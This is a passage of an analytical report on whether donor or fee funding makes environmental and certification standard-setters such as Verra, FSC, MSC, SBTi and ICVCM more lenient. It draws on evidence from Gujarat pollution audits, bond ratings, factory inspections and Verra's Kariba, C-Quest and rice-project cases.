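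The Bezos Earth Fund's departure did not make all of SBTi's rules stricter. The easier rules should attract more companies, which would please a donor that wants growth and also bring in more fees. But they may equally reflect honest doubts about what companies can control, and the new requirements are hard to explain as an attempt to attract applicants. The ban on offsetting survived mainly because SBTi's procedures gave the Technical Council a say and its staff were willing to protest in public. A fee-funded body could have both protections.

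### The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) judges fee-funded standard-setters such as Verra and Gold Standard. It assesses each carbon programme as a whole, then its methodologies. Credits that pass both tests can carry the Council's label for high quality.

The Council has persuaded more than a dozen programmes to change their rules, according to ICVCM's *Summary of Program Changes* (2026). Verra banned the double selling of credits and began requiring at least 40 years of monitoring for carbon that could escape. Plan Vivo, a smaller programme, introduced sanctions for assessors who perform badly. Cercarbono opened its assessors' calculations to the public so that outsiders can repeat them. ACR's only listed change is a commitment to publish its annual report.

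Ostfeld reports that Verra resisted the Council's plan to review methodologies independently, reportedly because it feared that many of its credits would fail. The Council went ahead, and in August 2024 it denied its label to credits from eight renewable-energy methodologies because the methodologies did too little to establish that projects needed money from carbon credits.

Three months later it approved three methodologies for forest projects, two of them from Verra, despite the long record of over-crediting in such projects. Two members of its expert panel resigned over the decision. The resignations show that the Council's own experts disagreed about the evidence, but the approval may not have been lenient, because older methodologies than these had produced most of the known over-crediting.

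The Council's critics object more to its origins and board than to its income. It grew out of a task force, backed by large financial institutions and fossil fuel interests, that aimed to expand the voluntary carbon market. According to Ostfeld, its board includes people with ties to the fossil fuel industry, financiers of mining and drilling, and major buyers of credits. The board also publicly welcomed the SBTi trustees' statement of April 2024, which was likely to increase demand for the credits the Council labels.

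The Council needs large programmes to take part, whoever funds it, because a label covering few credits would have little effect on the market. This gives it a reason to avoid rejecting too much, even if it earns nothing from an approval. It also relies on the programmes' existing assessors, whom developers choose and pay, so its label does not remove the conflict of interest in individual audits.

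Industry can gain influence through committee seats as well as through money. Danny Cullenward, the critic of per-credit fees, resigned in June 2026 from the standards board of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which writes the most widely used rules for measuring companies' emissions. The Protocol had set up joint working groups with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). McGivern and colleagues quote Cullenward's complaint that the groups' membership was "heavily tilted in favor of industry interests". ISO replies that its standards go through later rounds of national consultation, so no single expert decides the result. But the membership is confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the groups are balanced.

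### From grants to fees

Donors often fund a new standard-setter while it has few clients, and fees become its main source of income as it grows. Verra's tax filings, collected by ProPublica, show the later part of this change.

| Year | Donations and grants | Fees | Donations as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.34m | $1.86m | 15.5% |
| 2016 | $1.29m | $2.29m | 36.0% |
| 2019 | $2.04m | $11.8m | 14.7% |
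| 2021 | $1.52m | $39.0m | 3.8% |
| 2024 | $0.005m | $26.6m | under 0.1% |

Between 2016 and 2019, Verra's donors increased their giving by more than half, but their share of its revenue fell because fees grew fivefold. Donations themselves shrank only after 2019. By then Verra had little need of them, and a donor who wanted stricter rules would have had little financial influence over it.

The filings also show how hard it would be to find the yearly funding that Antonioli wanted before Verra gave up charging per credit. Donors would have had to give $26.6m to replace Verra's fees in 2024, and then replace them again the next year. The $26.6m is about 13 times what donors gave in 2019, their most generous year in these filings.

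Verra received grants again in 2025, which made it less dependent on its levy. But a grant to develop a new kind of credit can lead to more credits, and therefore more levy income, once the development is finished.

MSC now gets very little from donors. Donations fell from £0.91m in the year to March 2024 to £0.25m the following year, when MSC spent £0.80m on fundraising. Comparing that year's donations with its fundraising spending is a little unfair, because MSC had just hired a new fundraising director and donations vary from year to year. Its trustees expect donations to recover, but warn that new grants usually restrict how MSC can use the money. Money reserved for small fisheries in Kenya, for example, cannot replace royalties lost because of a stricter standard.

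### When donors count participants

A donor earns nothing when a standard-setter certifies a company, but may still want it to certify as many as possible. Foundations have to show their boards what their grants achieved, and governments have to justify their spending. It is much easier to count the companies that joined a scheme than to measure how much they changed because they joined.

Suppose a donor can support either of two standards for companies of similar size. The easier one attracts 1,000 companies, each of which cuts its emissions by 10,000 tonnes. The stricter one attracts 300, each of which cuts 50,000 tonnes. The stricter standard cuts emissions by 15m tonnes in total and the easier one by 10m, but a donor who judges them by the number of companies will think the easier one more than three times as successful.

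An explicit purpose of the grants SBTi received in 2021 was to increase the number of companies taking part. More than 2,000 companies had committed to the initiative by then, and by June 2026 it had helped more than 11,000 set targets. This growth may have done a great deal of good, since a strict standard that nobody adopts cuts no emissions. That depends on what the companies would have done otherwise, which cannot be inferred from the totals.

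MSC wants more than a third of the world's wild catch to be in its programme by 2030, up from 20.6% in March 2025. Reaching that goal would increase its royalties, but a donor who wanted to end overfishing might set the same goal. Donors have supplied 23% of the £10.5m raised by MSC's Ocean Stewardship Fund, which helps fisheries gain or keep certification. If the money helps a fishery improve until it passes, the donor gets more catch in the programme and better fishing. When improvement is slow and the deadline is close, there is pressure to be lenient because relaxing the standard is a quicker way to reach the target.

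## Evidence on whether the paying client changes an assessor's verdict

The effect of funding is hard to isolate by comparing standard-setters, because those with different kinds of income also differ in their founders, clients and markets. The best causal evidence on payment and leniency comes from research on assessors, although they check compliance and do not write the rules. In some studies the source of an assessor's pay changed while much else stayed the same, and in one the researchers changed it themselves.

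### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with a high potential to pollute. All but the most polluting of these factories hire and pay a private audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution in the air and wastewater, and report to the state regulator.

The system has strict formal safeguards. Audit teams need a new certificate from the regulator every two years, a firm can audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certification. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that many audits cost less than the measurements they required. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, but plants paid $480 on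 average, and people in the business said that a plant could buy a report for $200 to $300. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) reported in a draft of the paper that many of the most reputable auditors had scaled back or closed their audit businesses to concentrate on consulting.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They left 240 plants, selected at random, under the old rules. For the other 233 they made four changes:

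- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat fee of about $900 in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. They called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year they tied the fee to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

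Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of the plants that were under the old rules. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' findings in both groups.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
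| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported far more plants as compliant than were. Their readings for dust in chimney smoke clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The engineers found that 59% of the dust readings at these plants were over the limit, while the auditors had reported only 7% over it.

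The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the dust readings show that some continued. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system, so the improvement did not come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

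Plants also polluted less when their auditors became more truthful. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

How the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few plants had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

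### Why the experiment cannot isolate payment

The new system changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much the auditor earned and how likely a false report was to be detected. The sample was too small to test each change separately, so the results reflect only their combined effect.

Auditors reported more pollution under the new system from the first season, a year before the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus cannot explain the whole effect. Their readings rose by another 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. There was also tentative evidence that a recent back-check made auditors more accurate at plants still under the old system. Checks and bonuses therefore probably both helped, but neither comparison was randomized.

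Duflo and colleagues doubted that the parts of the reform would work well alone. If plants still chose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one even if the money came from a central fund. Random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring pollution. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a market where clients choose and pay auditors whom nobody checks, but weak evidence for a reform that only moves the payment to a central fund.

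### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies provide a test in which the main change was who paid. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once sold their ratings to investors. Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974, according to Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011).

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang et al., 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in bond quality should have raised Moody's ratings as well.

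S&P chose when to start charging issuers, so some other change at the agency could have raised its ratings. But ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P would have had the strongest incentive to please issuers. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

The comparison shows that S&P became more generous relative to Moody's, but it doesn't show which of S&P's ratings were right. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann 2011) tests accuracy more directly by looking at defaults. Companies that had been with an agency for longer got better ratings than otherwise similar companies but defaulted no less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

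Agencies that charge investors can also be lenient. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold extra capital against bonds with low ratings, so a generous rating lets them hold a high-yielding bond with less capital. Investors who want this share the issuer's interest in leniency.

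The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that charging issuers produces less biased ratings than the alternatives. It points out that bonds with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis. This shows that the agencies could rank bonds by risk, but it doesn't rule out inflated ratings, because an agency that rates every bond two grades too high still puts them in the right order.

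### Factory inspections

Clothing and electronics brands often require the factories that supply them to pass audits of working conditions. Sometimes the brand pays the auditors and sometimes the factory does. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, used this variation to study 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

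Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations when the brand paid and about 5.9, or 8% fewer, when the factory or its agent paid. The analysis compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain the gap. It also controlled for the auditors' training and experience, and for whether the factory knew they were coming. Brands nearly always decided who paid, and in interviews the researchers found no sign that brands based the decision on a factory's record.

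The 8% difference is much smaller than the 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat. One likely reason is that most of these audits were done on a brand's behalf, so a factory that paid usually could not switch to a more lenient auditor. The two figures also measure different things. Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they could count only the violations that auditors recorded, not those that auditors missed under either arrangement. If auditors were also lenient when brands paid, the 8% understates the problem.

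Payment was one of several influences of similar size. Auditors found 4% fewer violations when the team included someone who had inspected the factory before. Mixed-gender teams found 7% more violations than all-male teams. Short and colleagues also cite research in other industries showing that assessors are more lenient when they face more competition or hope to sell the client other services.

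The average number of reported violations can hide how serious an unreported one is, because a locked emergency exit counts the same as an unmarked aisle. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified that it met a respected standard for working conditions. Locked exits and barred windows had trapped some of the workers.

### Auditors of carbon projects

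Developers choose and pay their carbon auditors, much as in the old arrangement in Gujarat. In July 2025 *Science* published *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, an editorial by Cynthia Giles, a former official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the law professor Cary Coglianese. According to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025), they blamed auditors' failures on both financial incentives and an unconscious tendency to read evidence in a client's favour.

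Carbon audits leave a lot of room for auditors to favour the client who pays them. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) reports that Giles counted more than 100 judgements by auditors in a single audit. It also describes a 2024 review of 2,346 projects, which estimated that more than 84% of their credits did not reflect real cuts in emissions. Giles told the climate news site Drilled that an auditor who informed a developer that 80% of its credits were undeserved "would not be hired by anyone again". On a claim for 1,000,000 credits selling at $5 each, that verdict would cost the developer $4m.

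This is a prediction about how developers would react. Giles and Coglianese collected data on the auditors who approved projects. They looked up who had audited 95 Verra projects that earlier research and news reports had identified as seriously over-credited. The projects protected forests, changed how farmers grew rice or distributed cookstoves. Of Verra's 33 approved auditors, 21 had taken part in at least one of the projects' 305 audits, according to REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, which reprints Giles and Coglianese's replies to their critics.

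The 21 auditors make up 64% of those on Verra's list, but that is not a failure rate, because the researchers deliberately chose bad projects. With 305 audits in the sample, most active auditors would probably have worked on at least one, regardless of who paid them. The figure is good evidence that the problem went beyond one or two rogue firms. It cannot show how much of the over-crediting came from developers paying their own auditors, because there was no comparison group of carbon auditors paid by someone else.

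Verra replied in *Beyond the Headlines* that four auditors had validated most of the problem projects, and that the 95 projects were less than 4% of all those it had registered. Four auditors could have validated most of the 95 even if 21 firms took part. To judge whether those four were unusually lenient, we would need to know how much of Verra's ordinary business they also handled, which Verra did not say.

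Verra also objected that the projects had failed for different reasons. The cookstove developer C-Quest Capital had disclosed alleged fraud by its former chief executive, and an auditor deceived by a client is not necessarily lenient. Verra blamed the forest projects' failures on its own outdated methodologies. The rice projects are the clearest case against auditors, because Verra itself suspended four firms that had worked on 37 of them.

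Verra defended client payment by pointing out that clients also pay for financial audits and food inspections, and asked, "Who else would?" But common practice is a poor defence, because in Gujarat it produced mostly worthless reports. Registries can also pay, as Isometric, a smaller carbon registry, does. It selects the auditors itself and pays them with money from buyers of credits.

Verra's better argument is that its staff review every audit and often reduce or refuse credits, which gives auditors some reason to expect that Verra will notice a bad report. But a reviewer who works from the auditor's report may see only what the auditor chose to include, whereas the engineers who did the back-checks in Gujarat took new measurements at the plant. Verra's staff had also reviewed the 95 projects. The UN body that oversees the Paris Agreement's carbon market gave Drilled a similar defence,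 saying that it accredits auditors and monitors them regularly.

The auditors' trade association accused Giles and Coglianese of selective sampling, and the two replied that they had never presented the 95 projects as typical. The association also said that auditors only check whether a project follows the rules, and that the integrity of the credits "remains the responsibility of the program operator". This is hard to reconcile with years of publicity, some of it from Verra, describing auditors as the people who make sure a project's benefits are real.

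Danny Cullenward, the critic of per-credit fees, agrees that auditors have a narrow job, and told Drilled that weak methodologies turn their work into "window dressing". Drilled's reporter saw an Indian project that claimed to have handed out at least 700,000 light bulbs but listed only about 20 interviews with users. If the methodology requires nothing more, even a strict auditor has to pass the project. Changing who pays auditors would therefore not prevent over-crediting that the rules allow.

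### From assessors to standard-setters

A large standard-setter has less reason than an assessor to fear losing a client. An audit team in Gujarat can take at most 15 plants, so a team at that limit loses about 7% of its work if one plant leaves. The average FSC certificate brings in about a thousandth of 1% of FSC's income, and even a developer with a claim for 1,000,000 tonnes supplies less than 1% of Verra's income. A small standard-setter with a few large payers would lose a larger share of its income if one left.

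Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation should matter more in markets with only a few auditors, but they add that recent American experience shows even very concentrated markets need outside oversight to keep reports reliable. The bond study supports them, because S&P's ratings rose when issuers began to pay, even though S&P was much harder to replace than a local audit firm.

None of these studies tests the greater danger to a standard-setter, which is that a new rule will drive away many clients at once. Gujarat's auditors applied limits set by others, and the factory inspectors worked from the brands' codes of conduct. Rating agencies do write their own criteria, but S&P's ratings rose only for certain bonds, which looks more like favours to particular issuers than a weaker rule for everyone. An experiment on rule-writing would need many similar standard-setters willing to have their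 source of income assigned at random. It would also need a way to measure whether a rule is too weak, which a pollution reading cannot show.

Evidence also suggests that control of an assessor, as well as payment, can bias its verdicts. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to companies in which Moody's two largest shareholders had important investments. The bias grew with the size and length of the investment.

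The evidence on assessors applies most directly to what a standard-setter's rules achieve in practice. When the client chooses and pays the assessor, as at FSC and Verra, the assessor can certify leniently even when the rules are demanding. Surprise visits would catch some of these cases, but the standard-setter would have to fund them and would lose income from the clients caught.

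## What Verra and FSC did when strictness cost them income

A standard-setter's motives are easier to judge when being strict means losing fees or paying for a mistake. Verra has faced several such decisions since 2021, involving forests, cookstoves and rice fields, and FSC has faced some over Russian timber and false claims. In each case it matters what the organisation chose, how long it took and who exposed the problem.

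### Verra's accounts after the boom

Verra's revenue nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, then fell by almost a third over the next three years, according to tax filings collected by ProPublica. Unaudited results that Verra gave its stakeholders indicate that it cut its costs by about a third in 2025.

| Year | Revenue | Costs | Surplus or loss | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $13.9m | $6.9m | $7.0m | $12.6m |
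| 2020 | $20.8m | $9.8m | $11.0m | $23.6m |
| 2021 | $40.5m | $17.6m | $22.9m | $46.5m |
| 2022 | $32.4m | $26.3m | $6.2m | $52.7m |
| 2023 | $29.8m | $39.1m | −$9.3m | $43.4m |
| 2024 | $27.8m | $47.1m | −$19.4m | $24.0m |
| 2025 | over $30m | about $31m | about −$1m | about $23m |

Rising costs, rather than the scandal, explain most of Verra's $19.4m loss in 2024. Its revenue that year would have exceeded its 2022 costs by $1.5m. Spending on salaries below executive level more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, from $9.1m to $19.5m. Some of the new staff may have made Verra's reviews stricter, but the filings do not show what they worked on.

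Verra's accounts also show that it could have afforded to be strict during the boom. At the end of 2022 its net assets equalled two years of costs, so it could have tightened a generous methodology and operated on less levy income for some time. By the end of 2024 it had spent more than half of that reserve.

Verra also changed its leadership. David Antonioli, who had defended charging per credit, left as chief executive in June 2023, five months after the best-known press investigation of Verra's forest credits. Mandy Rambharos, who was first listed as a director in Verra's filing for 2018, became the permanent chief executive in August 2024.

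### Forest credits and the new methodology

That investigation, published in the Guardian in January 2023, reported that more than 90% of Verra's rainforest credits probably did not represent real cuts in emissions, as Ostfeld recounts. Verra rejected the figure, arguing that the comparison areas used to calculate it did not reflect local causes of deforestation. But Swinfield and colleagues later estimated that 44 projects had claimed 10.7 times too much avoided deforestation, which implies almost the same share.

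Ostfeld also cites an analysis in Nature of the credits that the 20 largest corporate users retired between 2020 and 2023. According to the analysis, 87% of these credits were unlikely to represent real or additional emissions cuts. The figure covers more than forest credits, which suggests that the problem went beyond Verra's deforestation baselines.

In November 2023 Verra released VM0048, the replacement methodology under which developers no longer draw the risk maps. Verra had probably started work on it before the Guardian's story, since it can hardly have written it in the ten months that followed. Researchers quoted by Ostfeld found that VM0048 improved the baselines, but they still expected some over-crediting. The methodology does not count deforestation that a project pushes into other countries, and it underestimates the risk that stored carbon will escape.

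VM0048 has probably delayed a good deal of income. In an interview with S&P Global (2026), whose energy division is taking over Verra's registry, Rambharos said that 46 projects were at various stages under the methodology. Their estimated emission cuts total 37.8m tonnes a year. Verra's levy of 23 cents a tonne would bring in $8.7m a year, more than a quarter of its 2025 revenue. Yet two and a half years after releasing VM0048, Verra had map data for only nine jurisdictions, and Rambharos was still promising to get the supply to market as soon as possible.

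This is the best example of Verra choosing a stricter rule at some cost to itself, but the cost was lower than it looks because credits under the old methodologies had become hard to sell. Ostfeld reports that the average price of forest credits fell by 23% in 2023. A developer who couldn't find buyers would have had little reason to pay for more old credits.

Verra also lets existing projects recalculate their reductions under a newer methodology to qualify for the Integrity Council's quality label. In 2024 it set the fee for this at $10,000 regardless of the result, so the fee gives Verra no reason to prefer a high figure.

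### Kariba

The Kariba project began protecting forest in northern Zimbabwe in 2011. South Pole, the Swiss company that handled its carbon accounting, first expected it to earn about 52m credits. The estimate rose to almost 200m when South Pole applied VM0009, one of Verra's methodologies. Ostfeld notes that Verra's rules did not require anyone to reassess the baseline for ten years, even after South Pole knew of serious problems.

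Outsiders found the exaggeration well before Verra acted on it. The carbon-rating company Sylvera says in *Verra's Kariba REDD+ Decision and Market Impact Analysis* (2025) that its 2021 analysis found the deforestation forecast overstated by 75–90%. Verra started its review only after a 2023 New Yorker article, according to a Verra letter described by the Zimbabwean news site Bulawayo24.

On 23 September 2025 Verra announced that 15,220,520 (57%) of the project's 26,822,953 credits were excess. Companies had already used 10.3m of these to support environmental claims, and 4.9m were still in registry accounts, according to CarbonPlan's *Verra doesn’t have a good solution for excess crediting*. Verra invited the holders of the unused credits to cancel them, and South Pole cancelled 2.5m. For the rest, Verra asked the developer, Carbon Green Investments, to buy and cancel credits from other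 projects.

The developer replied two days later that Verra had issued the credits after five rounds of checks. South Pole says Verra's review confirmed that it had applied VM0009 correctly. The methodology was supposed to correct early mistakes by reducing later credits, but the project left the registry in 2024, before this could happen.

These are good objections to making the developer pay for everything. If South Pole followed the methodology, much of the fault lay in a rule that Verra had approved and earned levies from. *Kariba carbon credits dispute escalates*, in the Zimbabwean newspaper NewsDay, overstates Verra's role by saying it audited the project five times. Outside auditors do that work, but Verra's staff review their reports, and Verra issued the credits.

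Verra could have replaced the 10.3m used credits itself, but at, say, $2 each that would have cost $20.6m, most of its net assets at the end of 2024. In October 2023 it had planned a cheaper remedy, using its buffer pool of reserve credits. That would have taken 38–51% of the pool, according to *15.2 million fake carbon credits were sold from the Kariba REDD project*, a post on REDD-Monitor, a blog that has long criticised offsets. Using that much of the pool would have left other projects less protected, so dropping the plan was defensible.

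Although Verra measured the error strictly, the alternative it chose for dealing with the consequences was lenient. It costs Verra almost nothing and leaves the used credits valid on the registry whether or not the developer ever pays, so a company that offset a tonne with an excess Kariba credit can keep its claim.

### C-Quest Capital

Verra settled the case of C-Quest Capital much faster, although it involved one of Verra's own directors, Ken Newcombe. He had founded C-Quest, which distributed cookstoves in Africa and Asia. In 2020 Verra adopted a methodology that Newcombe and colleagues had written. The indictment states that Newcombe favoured it because he believed it would generate more credits than existing methodologies, according to REDD-Monitor's *Conflicts of interest and Verra’s cancellation* (2024).

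Ostfeld says Newcombe served on Verra's board from 2007 to 2023. The tax filings list him for most of those years but not from 2018 to 2020, when Verra was considering the methodology. The omission may be a mistake, because the lists for 2018 and 2020 both name another director, Mark Kenber, twice.

In October 2024 federal prosecutors in the Southern District of New York charged Newcombe with fraud, along with Tridip Goswami, who ran C-Quest's carbon accounting. *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme* alleges that C-Quest submitted false data from at least 2021 to 2023. In August 2021, for example, surveys in Malawi and Zambia showed only about half the expected reductions. Newcombe called this "a disaster for us", and prosecutors say the executives agreed to change the results. Employees also allegedly repaired broken stoves in the survey samples and then counted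 them as working.

Newcombe and Goswami deny the charges. Jason Steele, C-Quest's chief operating officer, pleaded guilty and is cooperating with prosecutors. In December 2024 a judge delayed the trial while Newcombe underwent cancer treatment (Carbon Pulse, *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial*, 2024). In August 2025 the judge declined a government request to speed up the case (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case*, 2025). The Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Newcombe* entry still listed no verdict in August 2026.

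Verra suspended 26 C-Quest projects on 27 June 2024. Less than four months later it announced that all 22 projects it had finished reviewing had exaggerated their reductions and received a total of 5,004,915 excess credits. C-Quest cancelled the same number of credits, and Verra reinstated the projects. REDD-Monitor complains that Verra published the corrected totals without showing how it had calculated them.

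The quick result owed a lot to C-Quest and the prosecutors. C-Quest reported the misconduct to the authorities before it became public. Prosecutors then decided not to charge the company, partly because it agreed to cancel as many credits as it had obtained by fraud. Carbon Green Investments faced no threat of prosecution over Kariba.

If the allegations are true, Verra was a victim of the fraud, and false surveys could have got past a strict methodology too. The conflict of interest is a separate problem, which a standard-setter can have however it raises its money. Rambharos told the Financial Times that Newcombe's seat on the board was "not inappropriate", since Verra asks directors to disclose conflicts and sometimes to step aside. Adriaan Korthuis of the consultancy Climate Focus thought Newcombe should have left much earlier, but said Verra had probably benefited from his knowledge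 and contacts.

### Rice fields in China

The 37 rice projects that Verra rejected in August 2024 had claimed to cut methane by changing how Chinese farmers irrigated their fields. They used a methodology that Verra accepted from the Clean Development Mechanism, an older UN carbon scheme. The methodology was only for small projects. Ostfeld reports that developers therefore split large operations into dozens of nearly identical projects, each just under the size limit. Many had documents written by the same consultancy and were approved on the same day.

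Some of the projects took credit for irrigation methods that Chinese farmers already used widely, and some farmers told investigators they had never heard of the projects. Verra's review took 18 months, according to Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Verra rejects China rice methane projects, sanctions companies* (2024). The review found that developers had overstated the area of the fields and lacked evidence that irrigation had changed.

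Verra then imposed significant sanctions on both developers and auditors for the first time. It asked the auditors to explain what had gone wrong and how they would prevent it happening again. When their answers were inadequate, Verra suspended them, though they can return if they fix the problems. Verra gave up future fees by rejecting the projects and suspending auditors, so this was a stricter response than at Kariba.

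Recovering the excess credits has been harder. Twenty-five of the 37 projects had received too many. By January 2025 developers had compensated for 480,000 credits and still owed 4.08 million, according to ESG Post's *Verra tackles outstanding carbon credits in rejected rice projects*.

Shell had represented at least nine of the projects and used almost 2 million of their credits to offset emissions from its gas shipments. Ostfeld reports that Shell ended its agreement with the Chinese developer shortly after Verra ordered compensation, and faced no consequences. Shell was the largest known buyer of carbon credits in 2023, so Verra had more to lose by confronting it than by sanctioning a small developer. It is unknown whether this influenced Verra.

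An anonymous account holder cancelled 960,000 credits from some of the rejected rice projects, and Verra counted them towards the compensation that ten other rejected projects owed, according to Climate Home News' *House of cards* (2025). Verra's rules allow this even when the cancelled credits themselves need replacing.

This doesn't have to make the total shortfall worse. Suppose project A has 100 excess credits that companies have already used, and project B has 100 that nobody has used. Cancelling B's credits leaves A's 100 to replace. If Verra counts the cancellation towards A's debt, the shortfall is covered only if B's developer supplies 100 good credits. Verra says B's developer would still owe them, but by January 2025, five months after the rejection, the rice developers had covered only about a tenth of the excess.

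The table compares the three cases, with levies calculated at 20 cents a credit. Verra adopted that rate only in March 2023, so the real amounts were probably lower.

| | Kariba | C-Quest | Rice projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess credits | 15.2m | 5.0m | about 4.6m |
| Levies on them at 20 cents | $3.0m | $1.0m | $0.9m |
| Time Verra took | about two years after the New Yorker article | under four months after suspension | 18 months |
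| Excess cancelled or compensated for | 2.5m soon after the finding | 5.0m | 0.48m by January 2025 |

Verra had collected these levies long before it acted, and they came to at most about $5m over several years. The cases are therefore better evidence of whether Verra will admit mistakes than of whether it will give up income. Verra did admit its mistakes, but it recovered the credits quickly only where the developer needed to satisfy prosecutors.

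### Raising prices in a slump

A standard-setter that loses income can look for more credits to certify or charge more for each one. Verra raised its levy to 20 cents per credit in March 2023, as REDD-Monitor notes in *Verra records largest ever loss of more than US$9 million*, and to 23 cents from January 2025. It attributed the second increase to inflation and the cost of running its programmes.

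The 2024 changes also introduced a $5,000 fee for reviewing each verification, half of which counts towards a later levy. On a claim of 10,000 tonnes, the levy is $2,300, so Verra earns more from the review than from issuing the credits. On a claim of 1,000,000 tonnes, the levy is $230,000 and the review fee is small by comparison. The change therefore weakens Verra's incentive to issue more credits to small projects, but not to the large ones that caused most of the over-crediting in forests.

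A place in Verra's paid priority queue costs $25,000 for a claim of 100,000 tonnes, slightly more than the levy on the same claim. The developer must also pay a deposit towards the levy and promise to request every credit that Verra approves. Developers can normally delay paying the levy by delaying their request for credits, so the queue brings Verra its money sooner. Only projects seeking their second or later verification can use the queue.

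Selling a faster service also gives Verra a reason to keep the ordinary one slow. Rambharos told S&P Global that the fees pay for more reviewers and so help everyone in the regular queue. The average review from start to finish fell from 169 days to 127, which supports this claim so far.

Faster reviews could also be less thorough, especially as Verra cut its costs by a third in 2025. Part of the speedup came from digital applications, which cut the time for cookstove projects from 163 days to 63. In November 2024, Verra also began matching the depth of its reviews to each project's risk, which works only if it can tell which projects are risky. Comparing the share of claims that reviewers reduced or rejected before and after these changes would help show whether Verra has become more lenient.

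### FSC and Russian timber

FSC put part of its fee income at risk in 2022, when it suspended certificates for trading wood from Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine. It still made a surplus of $8.0m that year, up from $5.8m in 2021, and $10.5m in 2023. The suspension is also a weak test of how strict FSC is about forestry, because FSC was responding to a war. Many of its European customers would probably have objected if it had left the certificates in place.

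Enforcing the suspension is harder, because traders can send Russian birch through another country and sell it as local wood. Two years after the suspension, FSC was investigating whether Russian birch was entering certified supply chains as panels and plywood, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. It compared samples with reference wood to check their origin, and was also examining the quality of audits in the region.

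That may be slow enforcement or a difficult investigation. FSC doesn't give the date of the first warnings or the number of certificates involved, so its account doesn't show which.

False claims about volume are a similar problem. A mill might buy 100 cubic metres of certified wood and sell 150 as certified. An auditor who sees only the mill's records can miss this if the records are false, but comparing them with the supplier's sales would reveal it. FSC was developing a system, FSC Trace, to verify material at each stage of the supply chain. In 2024, 30 years after FSC's founding, the system was still unfinished, and FSC promoted it mainly as a way to comply with the European Union's deforestation law.

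FSC would lose little income by catching ordinary cheats. At an average fee of about $1,070, blocking 100 companies would cost it $107,000 a year, or about 0.1% of its revenue. Its ten integrity investigations in 2024 are therefore weak evidence that it puts strictness before income, as is its screening of more than 14,000 applicants, which identified several as high-risk.

FSC's treatment of Asia Pulp and Paper, a large company, is a better test. FSC cut ties with the company in 2007 over its destruction of forests, and in 2024 signed an agreement on how it should make up for past harm. Keeping such a large potential client out for 17 years is evidence of strictness. The agreement could eventually let the company return and pay fees, so the test now is whether FSC insists that it make up for the harm first.

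FSC also sets itself growth targets. In Africa it aimed to add 1.6m hectares of certified forest and 10% more chain-of-custody certificates by the end of 2024. Certificates rose by 9.7%, but the certified forest area fell from more than 10m hectares to 9.74m. FSC published the failure, and at least in this case, having a target did not lead FSC to certify enough forest to reach it.

### Why FSC's fee income rose

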